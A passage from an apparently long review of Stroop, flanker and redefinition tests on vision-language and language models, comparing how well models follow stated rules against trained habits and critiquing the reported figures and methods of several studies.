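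Other items have a word or sentence over an ordinary photograph, or a sentence below it. In the property items, the text misdescribes a quality of what is shown. For example, a fancy cake is labeled "plain" or an elated person "miserable". In the knowledge items, the scene, such as a dolphin in the mountains, contradicts what the model has learned about the world.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. A dagger marks drops that could easily be due to chance.

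| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, reading the word | 95.3 | 93.8 | 1.5† |
| Stroop, naming the colour | 96.8 | 93.1 | 3.7† |
| Flanker, letters | 87.3 | 86.0 | 1.3† |
| Flanker, numbers | 85.9 | 82.4 | 3.5 |
| Object with embedded caption | 86.4 | 85.1 | 1.3† |
| Object with word across photograph | 97.7 | 81.3 | 16.4 |
| Object with sentence across photograph | 97.7 | 82.5 | 15.2 |
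| Object with sentence below photograph | 97.6 | 81.0 | 16.6 |
| Property with misleading label | 97.1 | 56.2 | 40.9 |
| Scene against common knowledge | 95.1 | 69.4 | 25.8 |

The classic color-word Stroop task produced hardly any effect here. On incongruent items, models named the ink color correctly 93.1 percent of the time and read the word correctly 93.8 percent of the time. If both figures come from the same models and pictures, the average model answered both questions correctly on at least 86.9 percent of the pictures, because the two error rates add up to 13.1 percent. The two correct answers differ on every incongruent picture, so the models were using the question.

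Wang and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on questions about the text with its accuracy on questions about the other feature. On Stroop items, 37 of the 43 models compared were balanced, meaning their two scores differed by less than five points, and only four did clearly better at reading. On items with objects, 35 of 47 models did clearly better at reading. Average accuracy was 82.0 percent for questions about the text and 72.1 percent for questions about the object.

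These results suggest that recognising a basic colour is about as easy for these models as reading a word, but recognising an object is harder. This fits the pathway model of Cohen and colleagues, in which interference depends on the relative strength of the two pathways. A large drop may therefore reflect a weak visual judgement as much as a strong reading habit.

On the property items, models were right 97.1 percent of the time when the label agreed with the picture, but they could have got that score by reading the label, so it doesn't show that they could have judged the cake or the facial expression unaided. Testing them on a neutral picture with no label would show whether they could. The three-step procedure for objects starts by producing such a picture, but the published comparison covers only congruent and incongruent items.

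The paper's overall averages are also hard to reconcile with its results by task. It reports average accuracy on the standard tasks of 85.2 percent for congruent items and 56.7 percent for incongruent ones, but every congruent figure in the breakdown is higher than 85.2, so no weighting of the tasks can produce that average. The text also lists flanker tasks among those with the largest drops, at 43 to 45 points, but the breakdown shows drops of 1.3 and 3.5 points for them. Either the two sets of figures come from different models or items, or one contains a mistake. The claim that congruency effects were robust across all tasks depends on which set is right, because four of the ten drops in the breakdown are not statistically reliable.

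### Accuracy below chance

Wang and colleagues also made harder, "squared" versions of their tasks, a format that comes from research on people. In the human Stroop version, the answer options are also colour words in coloured ink. Someone who sees RED in blue ink has to choose the option that says "blue", whatever its ink colour. They must attend to the ink of the first word and to the meaning of the options, and can make a mistake with either.

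A model that picks at random between two options will be right about half the time. A model that can answer some items correctly and picks at random on the rest will score higher. If a model reliably scores below half, some information is leading it to the wrong option. On 100 two-choice items, random picking produces a score of 30 or lower less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Suppose that the rule determines the answer on a share r of items, the habit on a share h, and the model guesses on the rest. Guesses are right half the time, and the habit is right only on congruent items:

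congruent accuracy = r + h + (1 − r − h)/2

incongruent accuracy = r + (1 − r − h)/2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h, and adding them gives 1 + r. The equations also hold for averages over many models, so they apply to Wang and colleagues' results for the squared tasks. The table's figures are percentages, and the last two columns come from the equations.

| Squared task | Congruent | Incongruent | h | r |
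|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 59.1 | 36.6 | 22.5 | −4.3 |
| Flanker, letters | 56.4 | 32.9 | 23.5 | −10.7 |
| Object with embedded caption | 64.3 | 37.2 | 27.1 | 1.5 |
| Object with word across photograph | 71.9 | 26.5 | 45.4 | −1.6 |
| Property with misleading label | 73.7 | 33.7 | 40.0 | 7.4 |
| Scene against common knowledge | 68.2 | 49.9 | 18.3 | 18.1 |

For photographs with a word across them, r is almost exactly zero, so guesses and habitual answers alone would produce nearly the same scores. Scenes that contradict common knowledge are the only case in the table where the rule seems to affect answers as much as the habit does. The flanker result doesn't fit the equations, because they give a negative share, which is impossible. Accuracy averaged about 45 percent across congruent and incongruent flanker items. Guessing and habit alone cannot bring that average below 50 percent, because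 the habit helps on congruent items as much as it hurts on incongruent ones. Something else must also have led the models to wrong answers.

Accuracy below chance shows that errors are systematic, but it doesn't by itself show that they come from earlier training. A model might misunderstand a squared Stroop item and look for the option with the same word as the picture. It would then consistently follow the wrong rule and score the same as a model with a reading habit. This is more of a concern for the squared tasks because they have more complicated instructions than the standard ones.

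The effect of model size depends on the difficulty of the task. On the standard tasks, smaller models were much less accurate on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while larger models did about equally well on both. On the squared tasks, smaller models were at chance on both. Larger models rose above chance on congruent items but fell below it on incongruent ones, and even the largest did not recover. Wang and colleagues compare this to people with more or less time to think. A small congruency effect can therefore mean that a model has overcome the conflict or that it cannot do the task well enough to be misled, and only the level of accuracy can distinguish the two.

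### Colour naming and the wording of the rule

Teker and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about colour words. Besides CLIP and SigLIP-2, they tested six VLMs that generate text, and they report that such models have a persistent bias towards the word.

They asked five of the six models "What color is the word in this image?" and sorted the answers by whether they named the ink colour, the written word, both or neither. On incongruent pictures, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, and InstructBLIP named only the ink colour 28.9 percent of the time. BLIP-2 named both colours in 31.1 percent of its answers, as in "The word BLUE is written in red". GIT's answers were split between the ink and the word, with 18.9 percent matching neither. LLaVA named the ink colour 54.4 percent of the time and was the only one to favour it. All five did well on congruent pictures, with GIT lowest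 at 80 percent.

These results are weak evidence about rule-following, because the question does not state a clear rule. "What color is the word?" can mean the colour of the letters or the colour that the word names. Teker and colleagues contradict themselves by describing the wording as "intentionally underspecified" while counting only the ink colour as correct, on the grounds that the instruction explicitly asks for it. A model that says "red" when it sees RED in blue may have answered a reasonable reading of the question. BLIP-2's double answers show that it had identified both colours. The question measures which feature a model reports by default, which is a habit in the absence of a rule.

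*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) uses a deliberately ambiguous prompt. Each picture contains a colour word, an ink colour and a background colour, and the prompt asks only for "the color in this image", so no answer can break a rule. In contrast, *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 13 open models were instructed to name the ink and also told, "Do not read what the words say."

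The sixth model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, did get explicit instructions. With a prompt to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour, it was right on 31.1 percent of incongruent pictures. With a shorter prompt to give the ink colour of the text, it was right on 60.0 percent. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it.

They then tried nine prompts, including the shorter one again, and accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent. The scores are all whole numbers, so they probably cover all 100 pictures, including the 10 congruent ones. If the model got those 10 right, its accuracy on incongruent pictures ranged from about 16 to 97 percent.

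Mentioning the word doesn't explain the range of scores very well, because the lowest-scoring prompt, which began "Ink color only", did not mention it. Clarity isn't a good explanation either. "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" scored 97 percent and "State the ink color of the letters" scored 37 percent, although both are clear requests for the same thing. One prompt of each kind isn't enough to show which feature of the wording mattered.

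These nine prompts are still the most useful part of the study for separating rules from habits, because the pictures and correct answers were the same throughout. A score of 97 percent shows that the model could identify and report the ink color, so an inability to do so cannot explain the score of 24. The model's ability to override the written word depended on how the rule was phrased, and testing only one phrasing could have supported almost any conclusion about that ability.

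Some of the study's figures also conflict. An appendix reports that Qwen2-VL matched the ink on 13 percent of pictures, below both main results. It gives 12 percent for LLaVA, compared with 54.4 percent in the main text. The appendix lists LLaVA as version 1.5 and the main description lists it as 1.6, which may explain part of the difference. The exact percentages for these two models deserve little weight.

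### Why the studies disagree about colour words

By Wang and colleagues' measure, 37 of 43 VLMs named the ink colour about as well as they read the word, but Teker and colleagues report that VLMs overwhelmingly favour the word. The inclusion of CLIP and SigLIP-2 explains part of this difference, because those encoders received no instruction, but the results for the text-generating models remain unexplained.

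The models' age may explain the conflicting conclusions. The six in Teker and colleagues' study date from 2022 to 2024, and several were built mainly for captioning and had little training in following instructions. The wording may also explain the conflict, since results for Qwen2-VL alone range widely enough to support either conclusion.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) put almost the same ambiguous question to newer models in *What Color Is the Text?*, and their results provide some evidence on this. A revised version of the study includes results for commercial models collected in April and May 2026. When the prompt asked "What color is the text?" and the picture contained a conflicting colour word, GPT-5.2 answered with the written word 13.5 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 8.0 percent and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B 2.0 percent. Qwen3-VL-Plus was highest at 34.5 percent. Nearly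 all of these models gave the written word far less often than the older ones seem to have, although the question was no clearer, which favours the age of the models as an explanation.

The scoring weakens the comparison. Zhao and colleagues used 59 colours, including denim, glaucous and icterine, and required the exact name. GPT-5.2 was right 7.5 percent of the time, and most of its answers were neither the correct colour nor the written one. The test may also trigger a weaker habit than one with common colour names, because models may be less likely to repeat a written "glaucous" than a written "red".

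The low accuracy does not mean that the models failed to see the ink. When shown plain patches of colour, Qwen3-VL-8B named only 8.5 percent correctly from the list of 59 colours, but 100 percent from a list of 11 basic colours. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that 15 recent VLMs identified the colour of text almost perfectly, but its font style poorly. InternVL3.5-8B, however, named only 18.2 percent of the patches correctly from the basic list, so its errors on conflicting pictures may be partly due to not recognising colours.

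The scoring method also affects Teker and colleagues' results. Answers that name both colours include the right one, and accepting them would make BLIP-2 look considerably better. But scoring can't explain Kosmos-2's results, because that model never mentioned the ink.

The most likely explanation is that newer models are less prone to report the word when asked for a colour, and that an unclear question made the older results look worse. Nobody has yet tested older and newer models with the same prompts, which would be necessary to separate the two influences.

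### Results from 2026 models

The bias towards the word returned in newer models when Zhao and colleagues moved the question into the picture. The picture showed the coloured word and, in black, the question "What color is the text?", while the prompt said only to answer the question in the picture. GPT-5.2 gave the written word 25.0 percent of the time, up from 13.5 percent. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.0 to 14.0 percent, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 2.0 to 51.0 percent. All 16 models gave the written word more often in this condition.

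Rare colour names do not explain the increase, because the colours were the same in both conditions. Zhao and colleagues also looked at the pictures on which five open models had named the exact ink colour correctly when the question was in the prompt. When the question was in the picture instead, the models answered with the written word on about 52 percent of these pictures. This estimate is rough (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 67 percent), because there were only 14 to 23 such pictures per model at each level of difficulty.

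The question is also text and is printed in black, so a model could take "the text" to mean the question and answer "black", which would not count as the written colour word. A more serious possibility is that the model takes the colour word for the answer to the question printed near it, as in a completed exercise. If so, it reads out the word because it has misread the layout, not because it has failed to suppress a habit.

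Zhao and colleagues warned three open models about the conflict. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of answers that repeated the written word fell from 44.5 to 4.0 percent on the easier pictures, but accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 percent, and other errors rose from 55.0 to 93.0 percent. Some of these other errors must come from the strict scoring, which counts "blue" for denim as wrong. Even so, the fall in repeated words does not show that the model has begun to follow the rule, since the warning may only have made it avoid that word.

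There appear to be no published colour-word picture tests of the flagship models released since those experiments. The closest test uses a different kind of conflict, between two written texts. İncidelen and colleagues made 300 pictures in which every letter position holds two letters, one drawn in thin, sharp lines and the other in soft shading. In their example, the sharp text is SORRY ROBOT and the shaded text is HAPPY HUMAN. They tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

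One prompt explained how the images were made and told the model to read the sharp text first, then ignore the lines and read the shading. All six models read at least 94 percent of the sharp texts correctly. None read more than 1 percent of the shaded texts, while ten people without such guidance read 96.3 percent.

The errors suggest that this was not a failure to obey an instruction to ignore something, although it looks like a complete one. If habit had intruded, the models would have given the sharp text again as the shaded one. But when they offered a second text, it was usually an unrelated phrase, and sometimes a few correct letters filled out with guesses. The Claude models mostly returned only the sharp text. They were following the instructions, because the prompt explicitly allowed this if a model could read only one text.

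When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the sharp lines disappeared and the models read between 93.7 and 100 percent of the shaded texts, so they could read this kind of lettering when nothing was drawn over it. At full size, the sharp lines seem to have kept the models from extracting the shaded text at all, and instructing them to report it could not help.

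## Conflict tests in text and words given new meanings

When a model names the wrong ink colour in a picture, it may have misjudged the colour. Text versions of the Stroop task avoid this problem by giving the ink colour as a written word. But they lose the contrast between reading and colour naming, because the right answer and the competing wrong one are both given as written words.

### The Stroop task in text

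Hou and colleagues told their 54 open-weight models to give the colour label and ignore the word, and set no time limit. They took the items and their order from an earlier experiment on people. The table shows percentages for the models and for 521 people from that experiment. The last row, calculated by subtraction, is the share of answers that were neither correct nor the word.

| | Models | People |
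|---|---|---|
| Congruent items, correct | 92.6 | 97.6 |
| Incongruent items, correct | 55.5 | 92.5 |
| Incongruent items, answered with the word | 37.6 | 4.2 |
| Incongruent items, other errors | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The models did a little worse than people on congruent items and far worse on incongruent ones. About 84 percent of their errors on incongruent items were habitual intrusions, compared with 56 percent of people's errors, so random mistakes explain only a small part of the drop.

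Lindsay and Jacoby's equations convert these scores into estimates of the influence of the word (W) and of the colour-naming rule (C). For the models, W = 0.926 − 0.555 = 0.371 and C = 0.555 / 0.629 = 0.88. For people, W = 0.051 and C = 0.97. On these estimates, the word interferes much more often for the models than for people, but when it doesn't, the models name the colour nearly as well.

The equations also predict that the word itself will be the answer on a share W of incongruent items. The predicted share is 37.1 percent for the models, and Hou and colleagues observed 37.6. For people, the predicted share is 5.1 percent and the observed share is 4.2. This tests the equations because the estimates did not use the count of word answers.

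However, if we assume instead that the rule overrides the word, the same scores give C = 0.56 and W = 0.83, and the prediction for word answers is the same. The match therefore doesn't show that the word overrides the rule.

Averages over 54 models can also hide different behaviour. A model that always copied the word would get every congruent item right and every incongruent item wrong. If 37 percent of the models did this and the rest named the colour, the averages would look much the same. When Hou and colleagues left out the three models that were not reliably above chance on congruent items, the difference between models and people grew slightly. But they point out that a model can get congruent items right just by reading the word. The intrusions were not confined to a few unusual models, though, since all 23 model families gave more word answers than people did.

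The congruency effect in larger models was much closer to that in people. Across all 54 models, the effect was 32.0 percentage points larger than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (weights), it was only 4.3 points larger, and just three of the nine exceeded the human average. This implies an effect of about 9 points in the large models and about 43 points in the other 45. The estimate for the large models is imprecise because there are so few of them (95 percent confidence interval −3.1 to 14.2), and the trend with size across all the models was not statistically reliable. Still, the overall average of 37 points describes the large models poorly.

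It is also unclear whether the intrusions come from habit. In the text version the model has to pick one of two written colours, and it may sometimes pick the wrong one without any special tendency to read the word. Stroop's reverse task, in which the model reports the word and ignores the colour label, would help separate the two explanations. If models made just as many errors on it, the problem would be selecting the right item, since a reading habit should cause errors only when the model has to report the colour. Hou and colleagues also did not give people the text version, so some of the difference between models and people may come from the change of format.

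### Flanker tasks and a rule found only in the prompt

In Hou and colleagues' flanker task, models had to report whether the middle arrow in a row of text arrows pointed left or right. The congruency effect, the drop in accuracy from congruent to incongruent rows, averaged 12.5 percentage points in the models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 18 of the 54 models were reliably above chance on congruent rows, so the accuracy of the other 36 had little room to fall. Among the 18, the effect was 31.9 points larger than in people. Using the same congruent scores to choose the models and measure the effect could exaggerate it, but the difference was still 34 to 35 points when Hou and colleagues used separate trials for the two steps.

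Arrows are familiar symbols, so a model has learned from its training text which way they point. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead used letters with arbitrarily assigned answers. The model saw a string of 5 to 11 letters and had to reply A if the middle letter was X or C, and L if it was V or B. XXCXX is congruent because the answer for both X and C is A. BBCBB is incongruent because the answer for C is A but the answer for B is L. The middle letter differs from its neighbours in both strings, so the conflict between answers distinguishes them.

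The congruency effect appeared even though a model has no reason to associate X with A or B with L before it reads the prompt. This suggests that the effect doesn't require a conflict between a trained habit and a stated rule. The six models, all from 2024, were right on only about 40 to 60 percent of incongruent strings, while people in comparable experiments get 93 to 96 percent right. The researchers averaged over 30 versions of the prompt, so a single unlucky phrasing can't explain the result.

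Llama-3.1-8B got 94.4 percent of congruent strings right and 47.1 percent of incongruent ones. The high congruent score shows that the model was not simply guessing on incongruent strings, even though its accuracy there was close to the 50 percent expected by chance with two possible answers. The equations for two-choice picture tasks also apply here, with the neighbouring letters taking the place of the habit. They imply that the middle letter determined the answer on about 42 percent of strings, that the model guessed on 11 percent, and that the neighbours determined the answer on the other 47 percent, because the model applied the correct rule to the wrong letter.

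De Langis and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 97.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 91.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 99.4 | 98.5 |

The reasoning version of Llama had received further training, so its weights differ from the original's. The Qwen comparison appears to avoid this problem, because the text describes switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The text calls that model Qwen3, but the results table calls it Qwen2. If the text is right, turning reasoning on reduced the congruency effect from 27.9 to 0.9 points without changing the weights. The model could therefore apply the rule to the middle letter, but it often failed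 to when it had to answer immediately.

Much of the difficulty is probably in finding the middle of a string, and a model that writes out its steps can count the letters. The written steps sometimes included doubts about where the middle was. They were several hundred tokens long, and just as long for congruent strings, even though any letter in a congruent string leads to the correct answer.

De Langis and colleagues also gave models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the rule changes without warning. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and works out the current rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect" after each card. Using the old rule after a change is this task's closest equivalent to a habitual intrusion. Healthy adults in an earlier study sorted 77 percent of cards correctly and made old-rule errors on 12 percent and other errors on 9 percent. With instructions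 like those given to people, eight models sorted only 12 to 41 percent correctly. Old-rule errors made up 2 to 9 percent of their answers, and other errors made up 52 to 81 percent.

The models made few old-rule errors because they rarely learned the first rule well enough to persist with it, so the low count isn't evidence that they adapted well. Explaining a strategy in the prompt helped some models, but the best score was still only 52 percent. A test of whether models can abandon a rule is informative only if they have first shown they can follow it.

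### Redefined operators in logic

In Boolean algebra, variables are either true (1) or false (0). AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three commercial models a problem that redefines AB as A + B and asks them to simplify AB + A′B. Under the stated definition, this becomes

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1

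because either A or A′ is always true. With the usual meaning of AB, the result is different:

AB + A′B = (A + A′)B = B

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, the answer that follows from the old meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition. The problem is elementary, so the two models that answered wrongly could probably do the algebra.

Another problem described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate outputs 0 only in that case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard definition, which Thota and colleagues counted as an error. This is a different kind of failure from the answer B, because the user may have written the description by mistake and the model at least detected the conflict. The response can be called a failure to follow a rule only if the prompt makes clear that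 the user intends to redefine the gate.

The study is too small to show how common such errors are. It has 30 problems, and the published percentages imply that only seven of them redefine an operator or a gate. Claude and ChatGPT each got one of the seven wrong, and Gemini got two wrong. The published breakdown doesn't support Thota and colleagues' claim that all three models did worst on this type of problem. ChatGPT did slightly worse on questions about ambiguous hardware, and Claude and Gemini did just as badly on questions that left out necessary information.

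Wu and Xiao's much larger set of redefined words gives a better idea of how often current models make outright errors. GPT-6 Astra made so few errors on the short items that counting them is barely informative. The old meaning could still lower the probability of the correct answer without changing the model's answer.

### Interference behind a correct answer

Wang (2026, not the Wang who led the picture tests) measured this kind of hidden interference in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to continue a sentence giving "a word related to" doctor. Wang calculated the log-probability margin between the rule's answer, "forest", and the habitual answer, "hospital".

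The margin alone doesn't show how much the old meaning of "doctor" affected it. The model may be more likely to repeat "forest" because it has just appeared in the prompt, and one answer may be more common than the other. Wang therefore replaced "doctor" with a word such as "class", which has no strong connection to either answer. The glossary then defines "class" as "forest", and the question asks for a word related to "class". The answers stay the same, so their length and frequency can't explain a difference between the margins.

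The interference is the average margin with neutral words minus the margin with the familiar word:

interference = average neutral margin − conflict margin

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, the margin was +8.03 with "doctor" and +16.78 with "class". The interference was 16.78 − 8.03 = 8.75 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Averaging over six neutral words instead of using only "class" gave almost the same result, 8.61.

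Expressed as ratios, these margins are easier to interpret. With "doctor", the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", and with "class", about 19 million times. The familiar word "doctor" thus reduced the advantage of the rule's answer by a factor of more than 6,000. An accuracy test that compared only these two answers would still have recorded two correct responses and no congruency effect.

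On this item the interference makes practically no difference, because a ratio of 3,000 to 1 is already overwhelming. If the neutral margin were 5 nats, however, the same interference would reduce it to −3.75 and make "hospital" about 40 times as probable as "forest". A model can therefore withstand more interference when the definition supports the new answer more strongly.

The margin compares only two candidates, so a large positive margin doesn't show that the rule's answer was the most probable of all possible words. For example, if "doctor" means "forest", then "tree" is also related to "doctor" and is arguably a better answer than "forest" itself.

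### How interference varies with the strength of the habit

Wang tested 176 words in four prompt formats on 11 open models from 2023 and 2024. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, making them much smaller than today's leading models. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. This means a familiar word reduced the new answer's relative advantage by a factor of roughly 4 to 15.

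Familiar words did not always cause interference. It was positive in 95 percent of cases in OLMo-1B but only 61 percent in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B had less average interference than the untuned versions, but the two smallest models tested in both versions had more with tuning. In a statistical analysis that accounted for items, prompt formats and model families, both tuning and larger size were associated with less interference.

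Interference also depended on how the rule was worded. It averaged 3.15 nats when the definition was presented as the rule of a game, and between 1.75 and 2.06 nats when it was presented in a glossary, in a technical document or as a definition limited to one passage. The average effect had the same direction in every format.

Wang used four kinds of redefinition. The table gives each example's habitual answer in brackets. The last column shows how much interference rose per additional nat of preference for the habitual answer, and the dagger marks a value not reliably different from zero.

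| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Cases with positive interference | Rise per nat of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" (tiny) | 1.16 | 70% | 0.026† |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" (hospital) | 3.97 | 92% | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" (animal) | 2.66 | 86% | 0.150 |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" (sewing) | 2.54 | 84% | 0.185 |

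Wang measured the strength of a habit by removing the definition and asking each model for a word related to "doctor". The higher the probability of "hospital" relative to "forest", the stronger the habit. Wang could then check whether words with stronger habits also caused more interference when the definition was restored.

For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the amount of interference followed the model's ordinary preference for "hospital", which supports the idea that the interference comes from habit. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if something else about "doctor" made it harder to redefine than "class".

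The relation is fairly weak, though. Each extra nat of preference for "hospital" reduced the margin by between 0.15 and 0.20 nats. If a definition added support for the new answer but left the habit untouched, the reduction should be roughly one nat. A definition therefore seems to remove most of a habit's influence as well as supporting the new answer. This resembles the pathway model of the Stroop task, in which the instruction weakens the irrelevant pathway without shutting it off. The comparison is loose, because an imprecise measure of habit strength would also make the relation look weaker than it is.

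Across all items, Wang estimated a rise of 0.114 nats after controlling for word frequency, prompt format and several other differences. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.08 to 0.15 in one version of the analysis and 0.01 to 0.21 in another that treated repeated words and models more cautiously.

Opposites are the exception. They caused some interference on average, but the strength of the habit did not predict how much (95 percent confidence interval −0.017 to 0.070). They also included the only case in which a familiar word helped a model on average, with interference of −0.63 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

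A simple account based on habit has trouble explaining this exception, because redefining a word as its opposite is the closest of the four to the Stroop task. The difference may come from the wording of the question, since the prompts for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word and the others asked for "a word related to" it. It may also arise because opposites are closely associated in ordinary language. "Small" may prompt "big" as well as "tiny", so the old association could partly support the new answer. Wang notes the first problem and suggests varying the question while keeping the redefinition the same. Until someone does this, the results for opposites shouldn't be used to explain why stronger habits cause more interference elsewhere. These uncertainties also limit what can be learned from Wang's interventions inside five of the smaller models, because those interventions used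 only opposites.

### When later sentences weaken a definition

A definition in a real document is usually followed by more text, some of which may use the word in its ordinary sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky studied the effect of a single such sentence. They use "letter" and "mouse" as an illustration, but the 870 pairs in the experiment combine 30 other words, including "dog", "river", "sleep" and "cold". All the results come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

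They first checked that the model was not just swapping the two words wherever it could. Under an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse", "letter" refers to the animal, so the model has a reason to use it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". But "mouse" still refers to the animal too, so the model has no reason to use it to complete "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the ___". A model that swapped the words mechanically would do so in both sentences. Qwen did so only in sentences like the first, where the new definition made the word fit.

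The researchers did find that words mentioned in the instruction became more probable in the cases where a change made no sense. They attribute this to *priming*, in which a word that has just appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to appear again. To keep priming out of their later results, they compared each prompt containing an extra sentence with the same prompt without it.

The extra sentence appeared without explanation between the instruction and the sentence to be completed. It used one of the words either normally, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", or in place of the other, as in "The letter eats crumbs". The table shows the four combinations.

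| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Preference switches from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Preference switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" becomes less probable, but the preference does not switch |

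The two reversals were large. The researchers repeated the experiment on 56 pairs with an instruction that applied to "the rest of this conversation". In this repeat, the probability of "mouse" in the second row of the table rose by 30 percentage points or more, and that of "letter" fell by almost as much. In the third row, "mouse" fell by about 40 points and "letter" rose by about 50. The weaker effect in the last row did not appear with this wording, so it is less certain than the reversals.

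The sentences had little effect without an instruction. Reading "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of the ordinary answer, "mouse", by about 5 percentage points and hardly changed that of "letter". The reversals therefore depend on the combination of instruction and sentence. They can't be due only to a trained habit, or only to the model repeating what it has just read, since either would have had much the same effect without the instruction.

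Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model treats a redefinition as evidence about a word's meaning, which later evidence can outweigh, rather than as a fixed rule. This fits the data, but it is harder to say whether the model broke a rule. The instruction changes how to read "letter" but leaves "mouse" with its usual meaning, so when the model goes back to writing "mouse" after "The mouse eats crumbs", it is using a word that still correctly names the animal. In Wang's test, by contrast, a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" gives no support for "hospital".

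A related problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their instruction concerns how the model interprets words, while their test measures which words it produces. This matters for two of their alternative instructions. One told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them, so a model that obeyed literally would go on writing "mouse" for the animal, with or without an extra sentence. The other limited the redefinition to "the next sentence only", so it should have expired as soon as any sentence came between the instruction and the test.

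Goworek and Dubossarsky nevertheless report the same general pattern with all four alternative wordings. If the pattern holds in detail for these two wordings, the model was not following the instruction literally, even when its answers changed in the expected direction. A shift towards the new word would then show that the model had responded to the redefinition, but not that it had followed the stated limits on when and how to use the word.

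## Answers reassigned by example

A prompt can also reassign answers through examples, without stating a rule. Suppose it contains a series of film reviews, each followed by a label. "A warm and funny film" is labeled "negative", "two hours I will never get back" is labeled "positive", and the other examples follow the same pattern. The model then has to label a final review, which praises a film. It answers "negative" if it has inferred that the labels are swapped, and "positive" if it uses the words as they were used in its training text.

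Researchers call answers reassigned by example *flipped labels*. To answer as the examples do, a model has to work out the new mapping and then apply it despite its habit of calling praise "positive". It can fail at either step, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

### Random, exchanged and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are easy to confuse with two other changes to the examples.

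| Labels in the examples | Label after praise | Label after criticism | Mapping the examples teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | the usual one |
| Random | either | either | none |
| Exchanged | negative | positive | the opposite of the usual one |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | a new one, with no habit against it |

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a model's examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy, so their models must have been getting most of their answers from earlier training. Random labels contain no new mapping to learn, so this result doesn't show that the models were unable to learn one. The finding doesn't hold for every model. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave seven small models 16 examples each, and all seven scored 3 to 7 points lower when only half the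 labels were correct.

Meaningless labels test whether a model can learn a mapping when no habit opposes it. They correspond to the neutral items in a Stroop task. Only swapped labels set the mapping in the examples against the habit.

A model may also learn which words count as answers without learning what they stand for. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight descriptions of animals labelled with five nonsense words in shuffled order, so there was no mapping to learn. When the next description fitted a dog, four models gave the five nonsense words a combined probability of 42 to 67 percent and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent. Answering with a nonsense word therefore shows only that the model has copied the list of labels. A test with meaningless labels has to measure how often the model picks the right one.

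The balance of labels in the examples also affects accuracy. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", none of Liu's six models got more than 12 percent of the dog descriptions right. Qwen3-8B got 42 percent right when one of the eight labels was "dog" and none right when all were "cat". Exchanged labels avoid this problem only if both labels appear about equally often.

### What the scores mean

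Some researchers swap the labels only in the examples and grade the test answers by the ordinary labels. Others swap the labels in both the examples and the test, so an answer that is correct under the first method is wrong under the second.

| Behaviour on a task with two labels | Score with ordinary test labels | Score with exchanged test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the examples | 0% | 100% |
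| Always follows the habit | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |

These figures assume that the model can tell praise from criticism perfectly. Let A be its accuracy when the examples have correct labels, and f the share of its answers that the exchanged examples reverse. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be reversed, its accuracy B with exchanged examples, marked by the ordinary labels, is

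B = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)f

and therefore

f = (A − B) / (2A − 1)

A model with 80 percent accuracy that reverses every answer scores 20 percent, not zero.

A score of 50 percent usually means that the examples have removed the habit's influence without overriding it. But a model could also score 50 percent by following the examples on half the items and the habit on the rest. An average over several tasks can also hide complete reversal on some tasks and none on others.

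### Model size and instruction tuning in 2023

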